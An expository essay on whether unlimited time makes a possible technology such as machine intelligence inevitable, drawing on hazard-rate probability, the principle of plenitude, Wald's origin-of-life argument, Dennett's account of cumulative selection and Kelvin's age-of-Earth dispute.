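# Does "enough time" make any technology inevitable?

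## What is the argument from enough time?

The argument from enough time is the inference that something will happen because it is possible and there is plenty of time. People have reasoned this way about the origin of life and the order of the universe, and now do so about machine intelligence, meaning AI that matches or surpasses people across most intellectual tasks (often called artificial general intelligence, or AGI). They argue that nothing in physics seems to rule out such a machine and that research has centuries to run, so somebody will eventually build one.

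Put that briefly, the argument hides most of its assumptions. Written out, it has four premises:

1. The thing is possible in principle: no law of nature or logic forbids it, whatever the cost or difficulty.
2. Each period (a year, say, or a century) gives it some chance of happening.
3. Those chances do not dwindle away as the periods pass.
4. The periods do not run out.

Therefore it will happen.

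The chance in premise 2 has a name in statistics. A *hazard* is the chance that an event happens in the next period, given that it has not happened yet. If the hazard is the same number *h* in every period, the chance of getting through *n* periods without the event is (1 − *h*) multiplied by itself *n* times, and the chance that the event happens at least once is

1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ.

If you throw a die until you get a six, the hazard is 1/6 per throw. The chance of no six is about 16 per cent after ten throws and about 1 in 9,000 after fifty. The mathematical core of the argument is that with any fixed hazard above zero, however small, the chance that the event still hasn't happened falls towards zero as the number of tries grows.

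The premises raise questions from different subjects. Premise 1 depends on physics and logic. Premise 2 needs some reason to think that people who try have a real chance, and for machine intelligence the usual reason is that evolution has already produced brains. Premise 3 needs probability theory, to work out how much dwindling is too much, and the record of past technologies, to see how much there has been. Premise 4 depends on how long civilisations last and whether they keep wanting the technology. Someone who accepts all four premises still has to ask what follows about any particular date.

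### Four meanings of "inevitable"

A person who calls a technology inevitable may mean that it is possible in principle, certain if the effort continues, certain eventually, or likely by a given date. It's easy to argue for one of these claims and end up believing another. Crewed travel to another star is a good example for distinguishing them.

*Starshot Is a Success (Part I)* (Benford, 2026) quotes the physicist Robert Forward's verdict that interstellar travel will always be hard and expensive but no longer counts as impossible. *Starshot Is a Success (Part II)* (Centauri Dreams, 2026) cites worked examples by Kevin Parkin, who modelled the system, in which beams push people to the stars in future centuries on sailcraft more than 100 metres in size. Even if Forward and Parkin are right, it doesn't follow that steady effort would get a crew there. Each failed attempt might use up more money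 and goodwill than it returns in knowledge. The hazard would then fall with every attempt, which would cast doubt on premise 3.

Now suppose that this worry is unfounded, and that unbroken work on starships would certainly succeed. Success would still depend on the work continuing. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's technological completion conjecture, that all important basic capabilities that are possible will be obtained, explicitly includes such a condition: research and development must not effectively cease. Scientific American's *How a Billionaire's Plan to Reach Another Star Fell Apart* describes an effort that did stop, Breakthrough Starshot, which the investor Yuri Milner announced in 2016. The plan was for powerful lasers to drive tiny probes, far too small for a crew, to 20 per cent of the speed of light and on towards Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system. The programme's executive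 director, Pete Worden, told the magazine that he and his colleagues had put it on hold. Benford disputes that it fell apart, saying that the first phase looked for show-stoppers and credible ways round them, as intended, and that the 2024 pause was for restructuring. Even if Benford is right, the pause matters. It did not change what is physically possible, but a starship has a hazard of roughly zero while nobody is working on it.

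Suppose, finally, that the effort never stops and that the hazard is 1 in 10,000 every year, an invented figure. A crewed starship is then certain eventually, but the chance of one by 2100 is about 0.7 per cent, and it takes some 6,900 years to reach 50 per cent. "It will happen" is an *eventual claim*, a claim that something will happen, with no date attached. "There is a 0.7 per cent chance of it by 2100" is a *dated forecast*, a probability that something happens by a stated date. Events can count against a dated forecast, but no missed date, however late, can count against an eventual claim.

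A dated forecast doesn't require certainty either. A forecaster might give a technology a 90 per cent chance of arriving by 2100 and a 10 per cent chance of never arriving, which is the *probability of never*. So a technology can be likely by a given date without being certain to arrive eventually, and the reverse is also possible. Among the claims stronger than possibility, the only firm implication is that a technology certain to arrive whatever happens is also certain to arrive if people keep trying. Someone who has shown only that it will arrive if people keep trying can't conclude that it will arrive regardless.

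### The principle of plenitude

The oldest ancestor of the argument depends on neither probability nor the passage of time. In *The Great Chain of Being*, Lovejoy (1936) gave the name "principle of plenitude" to a family of ideas built on the assumption that "no genuine potentiality of being can remain unfulfilled". He traced it to Plato's *Timaeus*. In that dialogue, because the maker of the world is good, he envies nothing and doesn't begrudge existence to anything that could have it, so the world must contain every possible kind of living thing.

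On one reading, the appeal to time goes back to Aristotle. Hintikka (1966), in *Aristotelian Infinity*, argued that Aristotle accepted plenitude, possibly in the form that "no genuine possibility can remain unactualized through an infinity of time". This is nearly the argument from enough time, but without premises 2 and 3. Lovejoy had said the opposite about Aristotle, citing a passage of the *Metaphysics* on which a thing may have a potency and never realise it. Hintikka's evidence is that Aristotle allowed that people can imagine something larger than the universe, but denied that such a thing is possible because nothing that large ever actually exists. This reasoning works only if one assumes that whatever is possible is actual at some time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Medieval Theories of Modality* (1999) lists several rival interpretations, and scholars have not settled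 the matter.

One of Aristotle's own examples seems to be a counterexample to plenitude. A coat could be cut up, but it wears out first and is never cut. Hintikka replied that the coat doesn't last through infinite time, and the possibility of cutting it ends when the coat does, so that possibility hasn't gone unrealised for ever. The example illustrates premise 4. If a civilisation could have built a starship but died out first, plenitude, on Hintikka's reading, doesn't imply that it would have built one.

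Diodorus Cronus, a philosopher active around 300 BCE, defined the possible as whatever either is or will be true, according to a report quoted in *Medieval Modalities* (Pasnau and Ahmed, 2020). Under this definition, the argument from enough time can't fail, but it is uninformative, because we would have to know that there will be a starship before we could know that one is possible. Boethius, who passed the definition on, thought it absurd because it implies that a man who died at sea could not have died on land. Aquinas objected that Diodorus had the order of explanation backwards, since a thing's necessity explains why it always will be.

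Aristotle faces the same problem if Hintikka is right about him. Von Barandy (2013) explains in *How to Save Aristotle from Modal Collapse* that if whatever is false for all time is therefore impossible, then "never happens" and "cannot happen" are equivalent, but Aristotle insisted that the false and the impossible differ. The modern sense of "possible in principle" preserves that difference. It means only that no law rules something out, so the argument needs premises 2 to 4 to reach "will happen".

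Physicists have a version of plenitude too. Science News' *Murray Gell-Mann's 'totalitarian principle' is the modern version of Plato's plenitude* quotes a 1969 paper on the unwritten precept that "anything which is not prohibited is compulsory". Gell-Mann got the credit for the precept, perhaps undeservedly.

### Philo's shuffled matter

In Part 8 of Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion* (1779), the sceptic Philo looks for ways to explain the order of the world without a designer. He revises a hypothesis of the ancient Epicureans, which he agrees is about the most absurd anyone has proposed. He supposes that the amount of matter is finite and that time is infinite. A finite number of particles can form only a finite number of arrangements, so over infinite time every arrangement must occur infinitely often, including this world and all its smallest events.

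Finitely many arrangements and endless time guarantee that *some* arrangement recurs forever, but not that *every* arrangement occurs even once. Suppose a dealer repeatedly splits a pack of 52 cards exactly in half and interleaves the halves perfectly, keeping the top card on top. The pack returns to its starting order after eight shuffles, so however long the dealer continues, only eight of the vast number of possible orders will ever appear. Philo therefore also needs to assume that the shuffling keeps giving each arrangement a chance, which is what premises 2 and 3 provide.

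Philo then offers a second and better version. Matter passes from one disorder to the next until it happens to fall into an arrangement that maintains itself and so lasts. That arrangement will look designed, because one whose parts did not fit together would already have fallen apart. This version needs much less time, because order has to arise only once and then persists.

Cleanthes, who defends design in the dialogue, answers that self-maintenance explains too little. He says people could have survived without two eyes and two ears, or without horses and dogs, and the world would not have dissolved without camels in the Arabian desert. Philo admits that his hypothesis is incomplete. The objection is fair but narrow, because Cleanthes asks why the order that arose provides more than survival requires and does not dispute that endless shuffling would produce some lasting order.

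### Wald's "at-least-once" event

The best-known modern statement of the argument concerns the origin of life. George Wald, a Harvard biochemist who later shared a Nobel Prize, wrote *The Origin of Life* for Scientific American in August 1954. Creationists have often quoted one sentence from it, in which Wald grants that the spontaneous generation of a living organism is impossible. TalkOrigins' *Quote #4.19* reprints the surrounding passages, in which Wald immediately adds that he believes it happened and asks what "impossible" means.

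Wald answers that people judge what is impossible by the number of trials that fit into a lifetime, or at most into recorded history, whereas geological time is far longer. Life also had to arise only once, after which growth and reproduction could take over, so what matters is the probability that the event happens at least once. If an event has a 1 in 1,000 chance per trial, the chance that it happens at least once is 63 per cent in a thousand trials and 19,999 in 20,000 in ten thousand trials. Given some two billion years, Wald concludes, time is "the hero of the plot", and "time itself performs the miracles".

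The arithmetic is right, though it concerns the number of trials rather than the amount of time. Wald counted as a trial any event whose outcome could be given a probability, so a thousand ponds in one year supply as many trials as one pond in a thousand years. But Wald says that life will almost certainly arise at least once *however improbable* it is, and this doesn't follow. Enough trials will make any event with a fixed chance above zero nearly certain, but any fixed number of trials will leave an event very unlikely if its chance is small enough. If an event has a one in a million chance per trial, the chance of it happening at least once in Wald's ten thousand trials is about 1 per cent. Two billion years is a fixed amount of time, and whether it was enough depends on the probability of life arising, which Wald himself said nobody had an adequate basis for calculating.

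The biophysicist Harold Morowitz rejected the figure of two billion years as impossibly short, according to Today in Science History's *George Wald Quotes on Life*. TalkOrigins estimates that the time available was really about 700 million years, and adds that this isn't obviously too short. The chance per trial is unknown, so we can't tell whether either period was long enough.

A reader named R. L. Probst wrote in to say that the chance was known and was hopelessly small. He cited a calculation by the physicist Charles-Eugène Guye that a volume of matter the size of the Earth would need about 10²⁴³ billion years to form a single protein molecule. Guye had pictured atoms shaken together until they happened to line up as a finished protein. Wald replied that he meant a series of small reactions, none of them perhaps much harder than a collision between two bodies. He pointed to Stanley Miller's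 experiment of the year before, in which a week of electric sparks through water vapour, methane, hydrogen and ammonia had produced amino acids in quantity. The wait for the next small step may be short even if the wait for a whole protein to form at once is immense, and much of Daniel Dennett's account of evolution rests on that difference.

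## How much of evolution's work did time do?

In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea*, the American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1995) sums up Darwin's theory as an offer: "Give me Order, he says, and time, and I will give you Design." Dennett uses "order" to mean mere regularity, like that of planetary orbits, and "design" to mean regularity that serves a purpose, as the parts of an eye serve seeing. He thinks time yields next to nothing unless a particular kind of process is running, and that Darwin's achievement was to describe that process. The quotation doesn't mention the process, so on a quick reading it could suggest that matter obeying laws will produce eyes given enough time.

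### A procedure without a mind

The process is an algorithm, a formal procedure that always gives a certain kind of result if its steps are carried out without a mistake. Dennett stresses that the material doesn't matter (long division works as well in skywriting as in pencil) and that no step needs understanding, so a simple machine can perform each one.

Natural selection fits this description because Darwin's core argument is conditional. The biologist Richard Lewontin set out the conditions in 1970, and *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) quotes them: individuals in a population differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and fitness is heritable. While these conditions hold, the population will change. Darwin needed a book to show that living things meet them, but his argument doesn't require anyone to intend the outcome.

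Selection could be certain to produce some well-adapted creature without being certain to produce any particular one. Dennett imagines a coin-tossing tournament with this kind of guarantee. With 1,024 entrants and ten knockout rounds, it is certain to produce someone who has won ten tosses in a row. Nobody can say beforehand who that will be, and the winner is no more likely than anyone else to win an eleventh. A tennis tournament rewards skill as well as luck, but its rules still guarantee only that somebody wins, not that the best player does.

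### The Library of Mendel

Dennett borrows a library from a story by Jorge Luis Borges to show how little time could do without the algorithm. The library holds every possible 500-page book with 2,000 characters per page, each chosen from a set of 100. That makes 100 to the power of a million books, whereas the observable universe contains something like 10⁸⁰ particles. The library includes *Moby Dick* and about 100 million copies that differ from it by one character, but a visitor who landed there at random would almost certainly never find a grammatical sentence. Dennett calls such numbers "Vast", with a capital V, meaning very much more than astronomical.

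Dennett's Library of Mendel is an imaginary collection of all possible genomes. DNA has four letters, and the human genome is about three billion letters long, so the library holds 4 to the power of three billion sequences of that length, a number with about 1.8 billion digits. All the sequences are about equally stable, so chemistry doesn't favor any of them. If every particle in the observable universe had tested a new genome every nanosecond since the Big Bang, they would have tested about 10¹⁰⁷ by now. A trillion times as long would raise the total to about 10¹¹⁹.

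Even with a library this large, blind sampling would work well enough if one genome in a thousand made a living thing. Dennett's claim that the Vast majority are gibberish is a judgement rather than a measurement, but it's a safe one for anything like a human genome. Even if 99 per cent of the letters could be anything and only the remaining 30 million had to be right, the chance of hitting a working text would be about 1 in 10 to the power of 18 million. Blind sampling would then work only if there were Vastly many unrelated ways of building an organism. The number of possible texts is still enormous for small genomes. The bacterium *Mycoplasma genitalium* has one of the smallest known, with about 580,000 letters, and there are some 10 to the power of 349,000 texts of that length.

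So blind sampling could not find a genome of this kind in any amount of time the universe could provide. Premises 1 and 2 of the argument from enough time hold here, but the chance of success per draw is far too small for the number of draws that time allows.

### Keeping the work already done

Dennett agrees with William Paley, the theologian who argued that design implies a designer, that a great deal of work goes into something like a watch. He calls this work research and development, and it takes time and energy whoever or whatever does it. Before Darwin, intelligent makers were the only known source of such work. Darwin saw that a mindless process could do it too, if it spread the work over an enormous period and saved the results at each stage. Search that keeps each partial success and builds on it is called *cumulative selection*.

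Evolution needs time in this account because a useful variant has to appear, its bearers have to outbreed the rest, and the next improvement has to wait for another variant. Dennett notes Darwin's admission that the time available was limited, so geological evidence of too short a past would have refuted the theory. But the available time is enough only because evolution conserves earlier work, so a lineage needs to search only near genomes that already work. Four billion years of shuffling DNA without that conservation would leave the Library of Mendel almost entirely unexplored.

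How much time is enough also depends on what has already evolved. Dennett uses the word "crane" for a product of natural selection that speeds up further selection, because a real crane stands on the ground and is built from parts already available. He contrasts it with a "skyhook", an imaginary device that hangs from nothing, which stands for any explanation that uses a mind or a miracle to get design past a difficulty. His least controversial example of a crane is sexual reproduction, since species that reproduce sexually can explore new designs much faster than those that don't. Genetic engineering is another, provided that the engineers themselves evolved.

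The Baldwin effect, named after the psychologist James Mark Baldwin, shows in more detail how a crane saves time. If exactly one way of wiring the brain gives a population's members a large advantage, and a near miss is no better than any other miss, selection can hardly find the good wiring, because nothing rewards a lineage for getting closer. Dennett compares such wiring to a telephone pole in a desert. But if the animals can adjust their wiring during their lives, trying changes at random and keeping the good one if they find it, those born closer to it will find it more often and so leave more offspring. Selection then favors getting closer, and the population may reach a design that it would otherwise have missed for ages.

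One objection is that this argument gives no rates. In *Review of Darwin's Dangerous Idea by Daniel C. Dennett*, Mitchell largely admires the book but points out that the theory of evolution couldn't be used to determine under what conditions complexity increases or how long it takes to move from one level of complexity to the next. She is right that "conserved work plus time" is not yet an estimate. We need a mathematical model to show how much difference conserving work makes.

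### Two ways to guess a word

*There's plenty of time for evolution* (Wilf and Ewens, 2010) describes a simple game in which a player has to guess a hidden word of *L* letters drawn from an alphabet of *K* symbols. In the first version, the player guesses the whole word at random and, if any letter is wrong, discards the guess and starts again. This takes *K*ᴸ tries on average.

In the second version, someone tells the player after each round which letters are correct. The player keeps those and guesses only the others. Each letter now has its own hazard of 1/*K* per round, and the game ends when the slowest letter comes right. The chance that a particular letter is right within *r* rounds is 1 − (1 − 1/*K*)ʳ, so the chance that all *L* are right is that quantity multiplied by itself *L* times. From this Wilf and Ewens derive the average number of rounds, which is very nearly

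(log *L* + 0.577) / log(*K*/(*K* − 1)) + ½,

where the logarithms are natural ones. For a large alphabet this is roughly *K* log *L*.

In 1986, the biologist Richard Dawkins made the *Hamlet* line "Methinks it is like a weasel" the standard example. The line has 28 characters, including spaces, and each can be any of 27 symbols (26 letters and a space). The player who must get every character right at once needs about 10⁴⁰ tries on average, and the player who keeps correct letters needs just over 100 rounds. At one round per second, the first game lasts some 10³² years and the second less than two minutes.

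The mathematics also allows cases in between, which come closer to the difficulty that real organisms face. Suppose that the player learns nothing about a letter until the whole block that contains it is right, and only then gets to keep the block. The average wait for the same 28 characters is then:

| Letters that must be right together | Average number of rounds |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 100 |
| 2 | about 2,400 |
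| 4 | about 1.4 million |
| 7 | about 20 billion |
| 14 | about 10²⁰ |
| 28 | about 10⁴⁰ |

Every row has the same word length and alphabet size. The wait depends overwhelmingly on the size of the largest step that must succeed before any progress can be kept. Whether evolution had enough time therefore depends mostly on how large the unrewarded steps were.

Wilf and Ewens apply the one-letter version to a genome. They assume 20,000 genes, each of which could be replaced by a better version, and a population with a million births a year. They estimate that each gene undergoes about 250 new mutations a year across the population and that one in 10,000 of those is an improvement, so a given gene has a 1 in 40 chance of an improvement each year. The formula gives about 400 rounds for replacing all 20,000 genes, compared with more than 10³²⁰⁰⁰ if they all had to change at once.

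Each round in this example is a year, so the model, taken literally, implies that a population can replace all its genes within about four centuries. No biologist believes that, because the model includes the wait for good mutations but not what happens to them afterwards. Most good mutations die out by chance while they are still rare. In standard theory, a mutation that improves reproduction by 1 per cent has only about a 2 per cent chance of taking over a large population, and doing so in a population of a million takes a few thousand generations. Wilf and Ewens acknowledge the losses and say that the calculation needs further modifications. Such corrections can greatly increase the estimated time without bringing it near the all-or-nothing figure, because many genes can spread at once.

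Two other omissions are more serious. Unlike the game, natural selection has no fixed target and no referee who knows it, so it can favour a change only if it helps now. A correct letter in the game is also correct whatever the other letters are, but a mutation that helps alongside one version of another gene may do harm alongside a different version. Real evolution does, however, have the advantage of starting from something that already works. *Schrodinger's cat versus Darwin* (2009) suggests a more realistic picture of the proverbial typing monkeys, in which they copy a meaningful text and make mistakes. Wilf and Ewens refute the claim that evolution had to find everything at once, but they assume, rather than show, that there was a path of small steps that were each rewarded.

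### Searches that would outlast the Earth

*The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation* (Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues, 2014) is about what happens where the rewards run out. It analyzes how long a population takes to discover a biological function it doesn't yet have, and how that time grows with the length of the DNA sequence. If the time is *polynomial* in the length, it grows like the length squared or cubed, say, and a sequence twice as long takes four or eight times as long to find. If it is *exponential*, every extra letter multiplies the time by a fixed factor, and the search becomes hopeless for long sequences.

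In their basic model, one sequence performs the function ideally, but the target includes any sequence that differs from it in no more than a set fraction of its letters. Outside the target, no sequence is better than any other, so the population drifts at random. With four letters, a random sequence matches the ideal in about a quarter of its positions and differs in the rest. Drift takes the population towards that distance from wherever it starts, because far more sequences lie there than anywhere closer. If the target extends to that distance, the search takes polynomial time; otherwise it takes exponential time, even for a population that starts only a few mutations from the target's edge.

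A typical bacterial gene has about 1,000 letters. Even if a sequence needed only half of them right to succeed, which seems very lenient, only about 1 in 10⁶⁴ random sequences would qualify. Life has existed for at least 3.5 billion years, enough for at most about 10¹⁴ bacterial generations at 20 minutes per division. The Earth holds something like 10³⁰ bacterial cells. If every one of them had tried a new random sequence in every generation, they would have made about 10⁴⁴ tries, which is 10²⁰ times too few to expect one success.

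Chatterjee and colleagues prove that the usual ways of shortening the search are not enough. Running independent searches in parallel doesn't help unless there are exponentially many of them. Recombination, the mixing of genes from two parents, shortens the search by at most a factor proportional to the length of the sequence, which is negligible when the search time is exponential. Scattering many targets at random through the space may not help either, and they find a similar threshold on some landscapes that do have slopes.

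New genes do evolve, so something must shorten the search. The proposed explanation is that evolution solves a new problem quickly when it has already solved a similar one. Cells sometimes duplicate a gene by accident, and the spare copy can mutate while the original goes on working. Suppose that a spare copy 1,000 letters long is two specific mutations away from a useful new function. The chance that its next two mutations are the right ones, in either order, is about 1 in 4.5 million. Most copies will mutate away from the target instead, and those will almost never reach it. But if duplication keeps supplying fresh copies at the same short distance, a few million attempts will be enough, and bacteria can easily make that many. The paper calls this process regeneration and proves that it makes the search time grow only polynomially with the length of the gene.

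A single drifting copy violates premise 3 of the argument from enough time. Its hazard is highest at the start and falls as it drifts away from the goal, so waiting longer for that copy achieves almost nothing. Regeneration restores the premise by repeatedly resetting the hazard. This requires a steady supply of starting points near the goal, which evolution gets by copying what it has already made. That supports Dennett's emphasis on conserved work. As an exception, Chatterjee and colleagues mention that some functions may be so common among short sequences that blind sampling finds them. David Bartel and Jack Szostak did isolate a new RNA enzyme from a large pool of random sequences. The exception matters for the origin of life, but it can't be the general explanation for long genes.

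Populations can also run out of time while their fitness is still rising. Biologists often picture a fitness landscape, in which each possible genome has a height equal to its fitness and its neighbours are the genomes one mutation away. *The Evolution of Fitness Landscapes* describes a worry, dating back to the geneticist Sewall Wright in 1932, that selection will strand a population on a low peak because every route to a higher one leads down through a valley. Artem Kaznatcheev argued in 2019 that many populations may never reach any peak. *Simulating Evolution on Fitness Landscapes represented by Valued Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2019), a project to build a simulator for testing this claim, explains its basis, which is that if evolution is a computation that increases fitness, it can't efficiently solve problems that no computation solves efficiently.

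The preprint that came before that paper, *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes* (2013), makes this precise for a standard family of model landscapes in which the effect of each gene depends on two others. It shows that if some problems of finding a local optimum have no polynomial-time solution, as most computer scientists assume, then any evolutionary process will take longer than polynomial time to reach even a local peak on some of these landscapes. A population might improve at every step and still be exponentially many steps from a peak.

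Kaznatcheev's result is about the worst cases. It doesn't establish how many real landscapes are hard, and a population that never reaches a peak may still keep getting fitter. The result shows only that, even if a best design exists nearby and selection always moves uphill, we can't conclude that selection will reach it within the lifetime of a planet.

### Kelvin's limit

Darwin had no such calculations, but he needed a long past and thought geology supplied one. In the first edition of *On the Origin of Species* (1859), he estimated that the sea had taken about 300 million years to wear down the Weald, a district of southern England. Geologists attacked the method, and Darwin dropped the figure from the third edition in 1861. The following year William Thomson, the Glasgow physicist who later became Lord Kelvin, published an essay on the Sun and presented a paper on the Earth that together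 seemed to rule out such numbers.

In the essay, Kelvin attributed the Sun's heat to its matter falling together and contracting under gravity, since ordinary burning would have exhausted the Sun in a few thousand years. He concluded that the Sun had probably not lit the Earth for as long as 100 million years, and almost certainly not for 500 million.

For the Earth, he used the fact that mines get warmer with depth, by about 1°F for every 50 feet. If the planet began as molten rock and has since lost heat only by conduction, cooling starts at the surface and works inwards, and the rise in temperature with depth grows gentler as it does so. The present gradient *G* then gives the time since the rock solidified:

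*t* = *T*² / (π*κG*²),

where *T* is the starting temperature and *κ* measures how fast heat spreads through rock. Kelvin took 7,000°F for *T* and 400 square feet per year for *κ*, and arrived at 98 million years. He allowed a range from 20 to 400 million, since nobody knew the properties of deep rock. In a lecture of 1897 he narrowed this to between 20 and 40 million, and probably nearer 20.

The limit looked decisive because Kelvin's two calculations used different evidence, gave the same order of magnitude, and rested on laws of heat and energy that every physicist accepted. Darwin had only a sense that evolution was slow. He told Alfred Russel Wallace in 1869 that Kelvin's views had been "one of my sorest troubles", and in the last edition of the *Origin*, in 1872, he ranked the objection among the gravest yet raised. He replied that nobody knew how many years species take to change,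 and that many people doubted physicists knew enough about the Earth's interior to date it. Dennett describes the first reply as a temporary loophole, since Darwin's theory wasn't rigorous enough to imply a minimum number of years.

The second reply was correct. In 1895 the engineer John Perry, once Kelvin's assistant, showed that if heat moves more easily in the deep interior than near the surface, the same gradient fits an age of a few billion years. Few people noticed. Henri Becquerel discovered radioactivity in 1896, and in 1903 Pierre Curie and Albert Laborde reported that radium continually gives off heat. In 1904 Ernest Rutherford told a London audience, which included Kelvin, that this new source of heat extended the possible age of the Earth.

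Adding radioactive heat to Kelvin's own calculation barely changes the result, though textbooks often present it as the physics he was missing. In 100 million years, conduction draws heat from only the outer hundred kilometres or so of the Earth, so heat from radioactive decay further down doesn't reach the surface. Kelvin's larger error, which Perry had identified, was to leave out the slow flow of hot rock in the mantle. This flow carries heat up from great depths and keeps the temperature gradient at the surface steep for far longer than conduction alone would. For the Sun, the missing physics was nuclear fusion, which Arthur Eddington suggested in 1920 and Hans Bethe worked out in the late 1930s.

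Radioactivity did provide a way to date rocks. In 1907, the year of Kelvin's death and 25 years after Darwin's, Bertram Boltwood used the decay of uranium into lead to estimate that minerals were between about 400 million and 2.2 billion years old. In 1956, Clair Patterson put the Earth's age at 4.55 billion years.

Limits drawn from physics do not always give way. Kelvin relied on the conservation of energy, which still holds. He went wrong by leaving flowing rock and the energy inside atoms out of the processes he applied it to. The extra billions of years removed an objection to natural selection, but the case that selection had produced the living world still had to come from biology.

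### What was selection bound to produce?

Even with the time restored, biologists could disagree about what it had to produce. In *One Fan's Pratfalls*, a reply to the geneticist H. Allen Orr, Dennett (1996) says the speed of evolution can be measured by how fast lineages move away from a starting point or by how fast they arrive at a particular product. His claim that there has been plenty of time for the observed variety of genomes to accumulate uses the first measure, so we can't infer from it how long a brain should take to evolve.

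Dennett uses the term "forced move" for designs that natural selection could hardly fail to reach. He takes it from chess, where a player sometimes has only one move that doesn't lose. His example in the reply is the pendentives of St Mark's in Venice, the curved triangles of masonry that join the domes to the arches below. The builders had other options, but pendentives are probably the best engineering solution, so Dennett counts them as forced. A forced move in biology would be a design that almost any lineage with a certain problem would arrive at sooner or later, because the alternatives are so much worse. The idea supports a claim of inevitability only for lineages that already have the problem.

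The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould thought few important products of evolution were inevitable. His book *Wonderful Life* (1989) describes the Burgess Shale, a Canadian fossil bed some 500 million years old. Many of its animals seemed to him to fit none of the main groups alive today, and he could see no reason except luck why some lines survived and others vanished. He argued that if we could rewind the "tape of life" and play it again, the living world would come out very different, and almost certainly without us.

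Dennett objected that Gould offered no evidence about what would happen if evolution were replayed, and suggested looking for some in computer simulations of evolving populations. He also accused Gould of wanting a skyhook, an exception to the rule that design comes from mindless, algorithmic processes. Mitchell, who works on such simulations, agrees that the claim about replays lacks evidence, but found the models of the time far too primitive to supply it. She rejects the skyhook accusation because an algorithmic process can have results that depend on accidents. Dennett's coin-tossing tournament supports her, because the procedure always produces a winner but luck alone determines who it is.

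Simon Conway Morris, who had described many of the Burgess animals and is one of the heroes of Gould's book, came to the opposite conclusion. In *The Crucible of Creation* (1998) and *Life's Solution: Inevitable Humans in a Lonely Universe* (2003), he builds his case on convergence, the separate evolution of similar designs. Octopuses and vertebrates both have camera-like eyes, and bats and dolphins both find their way by echoes. Apes, dolphins and crows have each developed large brains for their size, good memories and complicated social lives. Conway Morris reasons that if lineages keep arriving at the same solutions from different starting points, there can't be many good solutions, and selection must be effective at finding them. He concludes that something very like human intelligence was close to inevitable once evolution was well under way, though he also suspects that life hardly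 ever gets started.

Convergence is good evidence that a trait is easy to evolve when many lineages have evolved it. Eyes have evolved dozens of times, so we could reasonably expect them to appear again if evolution started over. But even these cases are not fully independent. Octopuses and vertebrates inherited related genes for light-sensitive organs from a common ancestor, and evolution might go differently if it restarted from a point before that ancestor.

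Bacteria allow something closer to a replay. In 1988 Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of *E. coli* from a single ancestor and kept them in identical conditions, freezing samples along the way. All twelve became fitter and grew larger cells, much as Conway Morris would predict. But only one evolved the ability to feed on citrate in the presence of oxygen, and it took more than 31,000 generations. Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008) restarted that population from samples frozen at different points in its past. They found no citrate-eaters among some eight trillion cells descended from the original ancestor, nor among nine trillion from the first 15,000 generations. Later samples produced them significantly more often. It seems that by about generation 20,000, an earlier mutation with no obvious connection to citrate had made the innovation reachable. This supports Gould, although another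 laboratory reported in 2016 that it had obtained citrate-eaters within about 100 generations under conditions that favoured them more strongly. How likely an innovation is depends on the population's history and surroundings, as well as on the number of generations.

Minds like ours are a harder case than eyes or citrate. A degree of intelligence has evolved independently in crows and dolphins, so a replay of evolution would plausibly produce clever animals. But language and technology that accumulates over generations have appeared in only one lineage, after more than 500 million years of animals with nervous systems. That one success proves the hazard was above zero, but it could still have been so low that most replays of the same length would produce no such lineage.

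## When does unlimited time make an event certain?

If a technology has a constant 1 per cent chance of arriving each year, it has a 63 per cent chance of arriving within a century. The average wait is 100 years, and with unlimited time arrival is certain. A smaller constant chance above zero makes the average wait longer, but arrival is still certain.

A falling hazard can change the outcome as well as the wait. Hazards might fall for ordinary reasons: researchers may try the most promising ideas first, or run out of backers after repeated failures. Suppose that the hazard in year *t* is 1/(*t* + 1)², so that it is 1/4 in the first year, 1/9 in the second and 1/16 in the third. The chance of getting through the first *n* years without the event is

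(1 − 1/4) × (1 − 1/9) × (1 − 1/16) × … × (1 − 1/(*n* + 1)²).

Each factor has the form 1 − 1/*k*², which equals (*k* − 1)(*k* + 1)/*k*². Most terms cancel when we multiply the factors, leaving (*n* + 2)/(2*n* + 2). That is about 55 per cent after ten years and 50.5 per cent after a hundred, and it approaches one half as *n* grows. The chance that the event never happens is therefore exactly one half, even though it could happen in any year.

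If the hazard in year *t* is 1/(*t* + 1) instead, it still falls towards zero, but more slowly. The chance that the event hasn't happened after *n* years is now 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × *n*/(*n* + 1), which equals 1/(*n* + 1). This shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so the event is certain given unlimited time. But the average wait is the sum of the chances of still waiting after 0, 1, 2, 3, … years, which is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, and that sum is infinite. Half of all waits end in the first year, but the rare long ones are long enough to make the average grow without limit. Someone who has already waited 99 years would need to wait another 100 for an even chance of seeing the event.

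### Adding up the hazards

These cases differ in the sum of their yearly hazards. As long as no single year has a hazard of 1, the event is certain to happen eventually if and only if that sum is infinite.

An infinite sum is enough because the chance of getting through a year with hazard *h* is 1 − *h*, which is never more than e⁻ʰ. The chance of getting through many years is therefore at most e raised to minus the sum of their hazards, which goes to zero if the sum grows without limit. If the sum is finite, there is some year after which the remaining hazards add up to less than one half. If the event hasn't happened by that year, the chance that it never will is more than one half, because the chance that at least one of several things happens can't exceed the sum of their separate chances.

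Two hazards can look almost the same for a long time and still lead to different outcomes. The table includes a hazard that starts at 1 per cent and shrinks by 1 per cent each year (0.99 per cent in the second year, about 0.98 in the third).

| Hazard | Chance by year 10 | By year 100 | By year 1,000 | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% every year | 9.6% | 63.4% | 99.996% | certain |
| 1%, shrinking by a hundredth of itself each year | 9.2% | 47.1% | 63.3% | 63.3% |
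| 1/(*t* + 1) | 90.9% | 99.0% | 99.9% | certain |
| 1/(*t* + 1)² | 45.5% | 49.5% | 49.95% | 50% |

After ten years, the chance that the event has happened differs by less than half a percentage point between the constant hazard and the slowly shrinking one. Nobody could tell from a decade of experience which hazard applied, but only the constant one makes the event certain given unlimited time.

In *The Probability of Nuclear War*, Avenhaus, Fichtner and colleagues (1989) applied this kind of reasoning to nuclear war, a disaster that could also end research. They assumed that the yearly probability of war starts at some value and falls by a constant proportion each year. The chance that war ever happens then stays below 1, whatever the starting value. In an invented example, if the chance is 2 per cent in the first year and falls by a tenth each year, the yearly chances add up to 0.2 and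 the chance that war ever happens is about 18 per cent.

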